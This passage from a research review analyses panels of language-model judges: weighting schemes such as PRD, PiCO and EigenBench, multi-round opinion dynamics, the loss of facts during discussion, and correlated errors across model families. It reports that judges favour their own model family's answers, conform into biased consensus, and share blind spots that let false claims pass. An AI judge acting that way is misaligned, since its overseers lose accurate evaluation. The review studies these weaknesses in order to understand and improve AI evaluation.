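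The same caution applies to a study of how models choose contacts. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had four models grow networks of 1,500 members. Each new member had a label, such as "liberal" or "conservative", and chose its contacts from a random sample of existing members. The networks formed clusters of similar members, and political and religious labels divided them most. The prompt gave little besides the label and each member's number of connections, so the models had few other grounds for choosing. If AI judges picked their own discussion partners, their choices could similarly reduce links between groups, even if every judge gave full weight to its partners' judgments.

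### Weights that the designer sets

Several schemes give more weight to judges that are rated well by other highly rated judges, though none explicitly rewards similarity. They rely on the assumption that a model that answers well also judges well.

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) has each model both answer questions and review pairs of answers. All reviewers start with equal weight, and a model's score is the weighted average of the win rates they give it. To set the weights for the next round, the scheme rescales the scores so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then divides each by their sum. Scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The process repeats until the weights stop changing. It brought the ranking of models closer to human rankings than equal weights did.

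*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives each model a weight as a reviewer and a score equal to the total weight of the reviews that preferred its answers. It searches for the weights that correlate most closely with the scores. It also repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring reviewer until 60% are gone, which leaves six of the 15 models in the experiments.

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, apply the idea to values such as kindness, where there is no answer key. From many pairwise judgments, they estimate T_ij, the probability that judge i would pick model j's response as the best. Model j's score is then

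t_j = t_1·T_1j + t_2·T_2j + … + t_n·T_nj.

The scores appear on both sides because a high-scoring model's opinions count for more. Chang and colleagues describe this as a rotating judgeship, in which each judge passes the role to the model whose answer it judges best. A model's score is the share of time it spends as judge.

The same equation gives each agent's influence under the DeGroot rule. In the earlier example, solving for t gives two thirds for judge A and one third for judge B, the same shares that their first scores had in the final agreement.

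EigenBench's scores can track ability. It ranked 15 models on graduate-level science questions without seeing the correct answers, and its ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one. A random order would be about 52 swaps away on average. Chang and colleagues concede that, for some traits, the models that show the trait most may not judge it best. For example, plain-spoken models may not be the best judges of plain speaking.

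A family preference can still distort such scores when one family has more members. Suppose a panel has six models from one family and three from another, all equally good. Each judge is 1.3 times as likely to pick any model from its own family as one from the other, roughly the preference Awuni and colleagues found. Each model in the larger family then ends up with about 9% more weight than each model in the smaller one. With families of equal size, the preferences cancel out.

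PRD and PiCO both have a cutoff that leaves some judges with no weight. This cutoff is the same for the whole panel, whereas each agent applies a confidence bound for itself. An excluded judge therefore has no influence at all, and the panel still gives a single verdict.

A designer can also favour dissimilar judges. *Chain-of-Models* had a second model audit a judge's verdict after a misleading cue. Auditors from the judge's own family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the cue. An auditor from another family could do better, though the best choice depended on the type of cue.

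### Whether this amounts to a cutoff

The measured discounts are small compared with those needed to keep model families' judgments apart. In the trials by Soffer and colleagues, a wrong majority labelled GPT persuaded models 42% as often as one from their own family. As a rough conversion, suppose each judge in the nine-judge panel gives every outsider 42% of the weight it gives each member of its own family. The other two families then receive about 46% of its total weight. Under the averaging rule with fixed family discounts, 32% of the gap between families would remain after one round and 3% after three.

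In the earlier example of slow agreement, each judge gave only 5% of its weight to other families, and 79% of the gap remained after three rounds. To agree that slowly, judges would have to give an outsider less than 3% of the weight they give a family member. Judges that keep returning to their first scores could stay apart with a much milder discount, but most of the remaining gap would then come from this anchoring. With α = 0.2, the families would end up 27% as far apart as they began, compared with 20% if judges ignored family.

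This conversion is crude because the rate at which seven peers flip a multiple-choice answer is not a weight in an average. The 42% figure also comes from averages over 12 models, some of which may have ignored GPT peers completely. No positive weight can explain the case where a correct outsider strengthened a wrong majority. If that happened round after round, families could move apart even though the average discount is mild.

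These experiments also provide little evidence about a cutoff based on the distance between opinions. On a multiple-choice question, a peer's answer is either the same or different, so there is no distance to vary. The personas in *Truth or Tribe* do vary in distance, and the preference changed gradually with it. Probine and colleagues, who worked with opinions on a scale, found that favouring similar ones barely improved their predictions. An experimenter could test for a cutoff directly by showing a judge peer scores at increasing distances from its own, once under its own model family's name and once under another's, and checking whether it ever stops responding to them.

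## What happens when language models exchange opinions over several rounds

The discounts measured in single exchanges are mild, but they could grow or fade over repeated rounds. Most groups of language models in multi-round experiments move towards agreement, and they tend to settle near an opinion the model already favours rather than the average of the agents' starting opinions. A panel made of copies of one model therefore seems more likely to share a single mistake than to split into rival factions. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026.

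### Which update rule the models follow

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, simulated debates between language model agents over several rounds and found that the agents' opinions consistently converged. They say the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". Agents were more likely to adopt an opinion that endorsed the statement under debate than one that rejected it. They also changed their opinions in response to bad arguments, especially fallacies of relevance and credibility.

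If models tend to agree with the statement they are discussing, a panel could reach a different verdict when asked whether an answer is correct than when asked whether it is wrong. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements and their negations for five rounds. Llama 3.1 8B leaned strongly towards agreeing with both versions, Qwen2.5 7B leaned towards disagreeing, and GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast showed almost no lean either way.

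For all six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the stance the model already took on the topic was the best single predictor of how its opinion would move. The other agent's opinion usually came second, although its effect tended to be the larger of the two for GPT-4o mini and Grok. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. Their fitted rule made influence proportional to the distance between the two opinions, and they left a version with a confidence bound to future work.

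In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested DeGroot's rule over a much longer discussion. Twenty copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, each reading only its neighbours' messages. Another model scored the messages, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for). Disagreement shrank exponentially, as the rule predicts, until the standard deviation of the copies' opinions averaged 0.083.

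But DeGroot's rule predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against with only 32% accuracy, no better than guessing. Groups could turn against Bitcoin even when most of the agents had started in favour, while their views on veganism became more favourable.

The rule did predict how fast they would agree. If λ₂ is the share of the slowest-fading disagreement that survives each round, then

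rounds needed to halve the disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln λ₂).

In the two-family panel where judges gave the other family 5% of their weight, λ₂ is 0.9, so halving the gap between the families takes 6.6 rounds. Yazici and colleagues told each agent in its prompt how much weight to put on its own last opinion, 60% or 80% in the main runs. When they left those numbers out, the final spread doubled to 0.165. Models therefore seem to respond to instructions about weights, so telling judges to discount other families by a stated amount might slow their agreement, though the experiment didn't test that instruction.

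Probine and colleagues compared eight rules for how opinions change and found that a pull towards a built-in opinion explained more than a preference for similar opinions. Each group they tested had 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and the groups discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding the built-in opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. Gemma's improvements fell in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly.

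In the fullest version of the rule, an agent's own last opinion received 60% to 70% of the weight, the built-in opinion 17% to 37%, and the other agents' opinions between 0.4% and 17%. When other agents have so little influence in total, it is hard to tell whether similar ones have more of it. The fits therefore neither support discounting by opinion nor rule it out. Probine and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which the Hegselmann-Krause rule described single steps well. But a rule that fits one step can go wrong over many rounds if it omits a slow, steady pull.

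Simple averaging does better on a topic where models have little built-in opinion. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five copies of one model discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The researchers invented the question to keep prior knowledge out. Each copy started with a different stance, ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. The table shows the total error of each fitted rule, where lower is better, and the weight that the Friedkin-Johnsen fit gave to an agent's first opinion.

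| Model | Error, DeGroot runs | Error, Friedkin-Johnsen runs | Weight on first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2% |

The two error columns come from separate discussions, so they don't show which rule is better. In the Friedkin-Johnsen runs, the prompt also repeated each agent's first opinion, which may have anchored the agent more strongly to that opinion.

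*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* compared three rules for predicting how models change their answers, using a task with correct answers, which is closer to judging. Three copies of a model ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms over five rounds of revision, each seeing one neighbour's answer. The researchers fitted the rules to some runs and tested them on a run they had held back. A score of 1 means the rule predicted every change exactly, and 0 means it did no better than predicting the average change.

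| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Averaging plus built-in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The third rule fit best for every model on the runs used for fitting, because it has more adjustable parameters. On new runs, it clearly helped only for Llama, and for gpt-oss-20b it did far worse than a constant guess. The two classic rules never scored above 0.13, so most of the round-to-round change in these diagnoses remains unexplained.

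Judges grading an essay or a program are probably more like the agents discussing vaccines than those discussing Noah, because they can assess the work on their own. If so, copies of one model would drift towards the same verdict even if random variation gave them different first scores.

### How a small bias becomes a group norm

Conformity can also turn a slight lean into near-unanimity, as Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, shows with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each agent votes +1 or −1, as a judge does when it picks the better of two answers, and m(t) is the average vote in round t. The next average is

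m(t+1) = tanh[(λ·z·m(t) + h ± γ/2) / T] + random noise.

Here λ measures conformity, z is the number of peers an agent sees, and h is the agent's lean towards the correct answer. γ is the strength of the agent's bias, with a plus or minus sign depending on which option the bias favours. T is the sampling temperature, and higher values make a model's choice of words more random. tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

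Near an even split, each round multiplies the group's lean by about λz/T. If that number is above 1, a small majority grows from round to round. If it is below 1, the majority shrinks until only a slight lean remains. Okawa therefore puts the threshold at roughly

λρN/T = 1,

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the share of the group that each agent sees.

Suppose that λz = 1, neither answer is better (h = 0), and the bias adds 0.05 in favour of one of them. Leaving out the noise, the equation gives these results:

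| Temperature | Chance that a lone judge picks the favoured answer | Share of the panel that picks it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 98% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 52.5% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the favoured answer's share of the votes grows from 55% to 65%, 80% and 93% in three rounds. The outcome depends on the first votes as well as the bias. If fewer than about 45% of the first votes go to the favoured answer, the panel moves to near-unanimity for the other one under the same equation. A lean towards the correct answer grows in the same way, so conformity can help a panel whose judges are mostly right.

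In small groups, the noise is on the order of 1/√(ρN), or about a third for nine judges that all see one another. Okawa therefore expects the change around the threshold to be gradual, and it was in experiments with 11 models from five families. The agents chose between two meaningless symbols, or assigned tasks to a man or a woman. At low temperatures, even a weak bias often became a norm that nearly every agent followed. Letting each agent see fewer peers weakened the norm.

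The theory fits some models better than others. When Okawa estimated λ from the gender task, DeepSeek V3 showed the strongest conformity, while the GPT-4.1 models had negative values, which in the equation make an agent lean away from the majority. That is hard to reconcile with the strong norms that copies of GPT-4.1 Nano formed at low temperatures.

Okawa's judging experiment used 148 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for comparing chatbots. GPT-3.5 had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Six copies of GPT-3.5, or six copies of GPT-4, picked the better answer, saw one another's choices and voted again, for seven rounds in all. Okawa prompted them to choose without giving reasons, then measured how much the judges favoured their own model's answers and how often they agreed with human raters.

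At a temperature of 0.1, an initial preference for the judges' own model became a group consensus within one or two rounds. This happened much less at 0.8 and 1.4. Below about 0.5, the judges also agreed less often with the human raters. The pattern held for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the GPT-3.5 panel is the clearer case because the GPT-4 judges' preference for GPT-4's answers could partly reflect the quality of those answers.

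These panels did not split into factions. Every judge belonged to the same model family, and discussion strengthened a bias they already shared. A low temperature, which designers often choose to make scores repeatable, made this bias worse. Raising the temperature, T, also weakens the lean towards the correct answer, h, because h is divided by T.

### Groups that mix models

Okawa's theory predicts that mixing models weakens biased norms, because the models respond differently to the same majority. To test this, Okawa compared single-model and mixed groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. As the strength of an added bias varied, the final average vote ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups (from 85% for one option to 75% for the other) and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups (from 75% to 60%).

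These numbers come from a synthetic task with no right answer. In the judging task, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models. Ten copies of the same model, run at temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7, showed less self-preference and agreed more with human raters than a group run at a single temperature. No one has tested whether judges from different families would do the same on MT-Bench. In the theory, a mixed group can also settle at partial agreement. An average vote near zero could come from a steady split or from judges that keep changing sides.

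In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), 48 agents classified medical statements as correct, incorrect or neither over ten rounds, and saw how many neighbours agreed with them. Some groups ran one general Llama model under different job titles. Others mixed 15 models from the Llama-3 family, most of them specialised in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. In the mixed groups, the share of agents holding the most common view started at about 70% and rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. The single-model groups started much closer to full agreement and still ended with more agreement than the mixed groups.

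Each agent also saw its neighbours' job titles. Matching the titles to the models' real specialisms had no detectable effect on how much agreement the groups gained, so agents apparently didn't benefit from knowing who the experts were. Predictions of an agent's final belief from its neighbours' beliefs improved by only 1.4 to 3.2 points when the agent's own model and title were added. All 15 models descend from the same family, so groups that mix models from rival developers could start further apart.

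The final part of the Noah study is the closest experiment to a panel with several lineages and selective trust. DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 discussed the question for 20 rounds, and the researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave the others. They report that this group moved toward consensus more slowly than copies of one model did, and suggest that agents with extreme stances avoided views very different from their own.

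The estimated weights don't fit that account well. DeepSeek started strongly positive and GPT-4o mini positive, yet GPT-4o mini had no estimated weight in DeepSeek's updates in either version of the experiment. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, 66% of DeepSeek's weight went to Mistral, which had started negative, and none went to Qwen. In the DeGroot version, Qwen got the largest share, at 76%. Each set of weights comes from one assignment of stances to models, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's lineage from the effect of its opinion.

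The agents' instructions described the others only as "individuals like yourself", and nothing made trust depend on similarity. No published experiment appears to combine judges from several model families, trust that depends on similarity, and repeated rounds. Shu's seven judges came from seven providers and deliberated anonymously over repeated rounds. Soffer and colleagues gave family labels, but only for a single exchange.

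### When division lasts

Language models can stay divided if the network keeps opposing groups apart. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 copies of Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B debate whether a ship remains the same after every part has been replaced. Half started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree" on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied homophily, agents' tendency to link to others with the same starting opinion, from 0 (links across the two groups) to 1 (links within them). In each debate, an agent could accept its opponent's view and move one step closer, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

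In some runs, agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The table gives the outcome after 100 iterations.

| Model | Homophily | Neighbours' opinions hidden | Neighbours' opinions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | Most agents move to mild or moderate agreement | Stronger shift towards agreement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | Several opinions coexist | Both groups remain, with some agents in between |
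| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | The even split remains | Most agents move towards agreement |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | The even split remains | The even split remains |

Neither model reached consensus when agents interacted only with similar agents. This resembles two model families that give each other no weight, except that the researchers cut the links, so the agents could not choose whom to hear. The researchers also set the update steps, so the experiment shows how a network affects these models but not which update rule they follow.

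Gemma's agents also stayed split when they debated opponents from the other group. Most of them moved once they knew their neighbours' opinions, so the split alone is weak evidence that the two sides discounted each other. Grok behaved somewhat similarly in the pairs that Brockers and colleagues tested, where the distance between two Grok agents stayed mostly constant. A panel can thus stay divided because its judges hardly respond to argument from anyone. Comparing how they respond to similar and dissimilar peers would distinguish this from discounting.

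A minority can also win if it holds the answer that the model accepts more readily. In one version, Cau and colleagues started 90 Llama agents at "strongly disagree" and 10 at "strongly agree" and showed them their neighbours' opinions. Agreement became the dominant view at every level of homophily up to 0.75, but the original majority kept its lead at a homophily of 1.

Prompts can also divide agents. In early experiments that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, agents played people with different backgrounds and beliefs. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) reports that the agents moved towards accurate information and consensus whatever persona they played. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, the groups fragmented only when the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. A designer could therefore create factions on purpose,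 or by accident by telling agents to defend a position, even if the models had no such tendency themselves.

### What discussion does to the evidence

A panel can lose information while its judges come to agree. Psychologists study this in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks, where each member knows something the others don't and the group must combine what they know to find the best answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that these groups talked much more about facts everyone already knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

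Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced individual facts through discussions among language models. They used GPT-5 to break 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and to mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Human annotators agreed with these markings about 77% of the time. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting stance of yes or no, and the group talked for three rounds. A fact counted as lost if no agent still mentioned it.

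The table shows the share of critical facts that remained after three rounds in which every agent read every other agent's messages. The researchers tested mixed groups only on the news stories.

| Group | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 only | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 only | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 only | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 | not tested | 60% |

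Across all the networks tested, single-model groups lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts. Discussion caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they talked, compared with 19% when they rewrote their answers three times without seeing one another's. The surviving facts were more abstract than the lost ones, so a judge's specific reason for rejecting an answer, such as one failing input, could also disappear in discussion.

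Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss of critical facts, because the group drawn from three families kept 60% of them and the group of GPT versions kept only 36%. But the three families differ a great deal on their own. Their single-model groups averaged 56%, and the all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups each kept more than the mixed group. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore come from replacing GPT models with ones that repeat more facts.

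Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 every fact that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round. GPT-5 judged that, taken together, these facts supported a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. The agents' stances also converged as facts disappeared. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and network, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, even though the agents had started with assigned stances.

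Wan and colleagues also tested group discussion on moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Discussion led to the wrong judgment in 19.2% of these cases. The researchers attribute the errors to lost facts, but assigned stances may also have contributed if the agents again started with them. The test could only show harm from discussion because it excluded every case that the single model had got wrong.

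Keeping judges in disagreement would not stop them from losing facts. When Wan and colleagues prompted agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed for longer, but the share of facts they retained hardly changed. Two factions could therefore keep disagreeing while both lost the evidence that would settle the dispute.

The loss of facts also makes it easier for false information to spread. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a false version of a news story and an opposing stance. GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when given the full article, yet 58.9% of the final group outputs contained the false information. Only 12.6% of the groups that picked it up early had dropped it by the end. The groups kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 32% in ordinary GPT-4.1 discussions of the news stories. One confidently mistaken judge could affect a panel in the same way, particularly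 if the others no longer mention the facts that contradict it.

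## How alike judges err, and what similarity weighting costs a panel

Discussion can spread one judge's mistake to the rest of a panel, but judges often make the same mistakes before they see one another's verdicts. This overlap limits how much each extra judge adds to the panel. It also determines what a judge loses by trusting similar models more than dissimilar ones.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

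In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

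Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The measure also ignores how often two models get the same question wrong. It is more useful for comparing one pair of models with another.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, where the architectures are often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models did, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

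The errors of the models a designer would most want on a panel therefore overlap most. Faulty questions may explain part of this trend, since a wrong answer key marks every accurate model wrong for the same correct answer.

Models from different developers can also be very alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this method overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key and underrated more accurate ones.

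Models also make similar errors in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from earlier work on other questions, and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster err in the same direction.

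### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli converted error correlations into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation across all pairs. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k equally noisy, independent judges divides the variance of their error by k. If their errors correlate, the variance shrinks only by the smaller number that the formula gives. With φ = 0 every judge counts in full, and with φ = 1 the whole panel is worth one judge.

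Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and at this correlation a panel of any size would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

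The table compares the accuracy of the panel, its best member, and a simulation in which the same judges vote independently. SNLI uses the same kind of question as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent votes |
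|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tasks. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have raised the panel's accuracy, by 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel can still be worth having, because a designer needs labelled items to find out which judge is best. Without them, the designer might choose the weakest judge, which was right only 64.4% of the time on MNLI.

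Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that models from different providers share confident errors more often than chance would predict. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's effective votes, to 1.94.

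For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and found that each set was worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Part of this advantage arises because the correct label is the one that most people chose, so people can rarely all be wrong together, whereas all nine models can be.

### How much ambiguous items explain

Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, where the "correct" label may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent voting would produce fewer than one such item. Of those 51, 36 were in the third of items that divided people most, and 22 had a "correct" label that fewer than half of the annotators had chosen. Some of these shared errors may therefore be defensible answers.

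But ambiguity accounts for little of the overall correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. If ambiguity explained the overlap, the correlation would have persisted, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The panel also had fewer effective votes on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, than on any of the three tasks scored against human majorities.

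These tests measure difficulty by human disagreement. If an item is clear to people but hard for every model, the shuffling would leave the models' errors on it unexplained. This is the worrying case for a panel, because its judges then share a blind spot that people do not have.

### When every judge is wrong

The number of effective votes summarises the correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half the items, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of items. If the number of wrong judges is always zero or two, with the four possible patterns equally common, they are never all wrong. If it is always one or three, again with four equally common patterns, they are all wrong on 25%.

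Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that accuracy is limited by how often all the judges are wrong at once, because no vote, weighting or rule for choosing among their answers can then produce the right one. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a set of mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, compared with the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.

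Chen's results also suggest that errors are slightly more correlated within model families than across them. In a pool of 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within and 0.38 across. Kohli found a similarly small gap, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them.

### Accepting the same false claim

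When one model checks another, the danger is a false claim that both accept, because no disagreement draws attention to it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often this happens in pairs of 15 open-weight models. Most of the verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones.

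Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share of false claims that both models accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that joint acceptance depends on how often each model errs as well as on how their errors overlap. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

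joint acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose each judge accepts 21% of false claims, close to the average for the first kind of probe. Two independent judges would both accept 4.4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 adds 6.0 points, for a total of 10.4%, and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.3, for a total of 8.7%. Cutting the correlation by more than a quarter therefore removes only about a sixth of the joint errors. Lowering each judge's error rate from 21% to 18%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would remove slightly more.

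The measured benefit was smaller than in this calculation, partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the reduction in joint acceptance on the first kind of probe was still one point, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer learns far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing the models' families.

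These results may not apply exactly to judges that answer in text. When text verdicts were adjusted so that models accepted claims as often as their probes did, the average error correlation was 0.25, close to the 0.28 for the first kind of probe. Joint acceptance was higher, at 13.3%, because the text verdicts were less accurate.

The formula also shows why accurate judges can share errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. If both judges have the same error rate p, a correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies the rate of joint errors by 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. With ρ = 0.36, this factor is 2.4 when p is 21% and 7.8 when p is 5%. The more accurate pair still makes fewer joint errors, but an estimate that assumes independence understates them by a larger factor.

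Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested three small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on true claims made false by changing a number or a name. All three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name was changed. The average error correlation was about 0.4 in both cases, so the larger multiple probably reflects lower individual error rates on altered names.

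Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A researcher asks two judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test misses a shared misconception if both judges consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

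### Judges with a different design

Even a judge that works differently from a language model may make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests two decision models, Decider and Jev, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The earlier count of repeated confident errors was for Decider. Three language-model judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Using more expensive models from the same three developers lowered the figure only to 94.8%.

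Uncertain labels may explain many of these cases. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on tasks with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. But the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven tasks scored on an ordered scale. Taking the median of their verdicts never reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

### What similarity weighting costs

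An invented panel shows how much information a judge can lose by favouring its relatives. Suppose nine judges come from families of five, three and one. All are equally accurate, with the same error variance. Their errors correlate at 0.6 within families and 0.3 across them. If judge i has weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and ρ_ij is the error correlation between judges i and j (1 when i = j), then

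effective votes = 1 / (sum of w_i × w_j × ρ_ij over all i and j).

With equal weights, this becomes Kohli's formula. The table gives each judge's weight under several schemes. In the last four rows, one judge averages all nine scores, including its own, and gives less weight to scores from other model families.

| Weighting | Each judge in family of five | Each judge in family of three | Lone judge | Effective votes |
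|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 2.11 |
| Best possible weights | 8.3% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 2.19 |
| Judge in family of five gives outsiders half weight | 14.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 1.93 |
| Judge in family of five ignores outsiders | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.47 |
| Judge in family of three gives outsiders half weight | 8.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 2.09 |
| Lone judge gives outsiders half weight | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 2.16 |

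The best weights favour judges with few related models on the panel, because each extra member of a large family mostly repeats the others' information. If a judge from the largest family discounts dissimilar models, it gives more weight to repeated information and less to the scores most likely to correct its mistakes.

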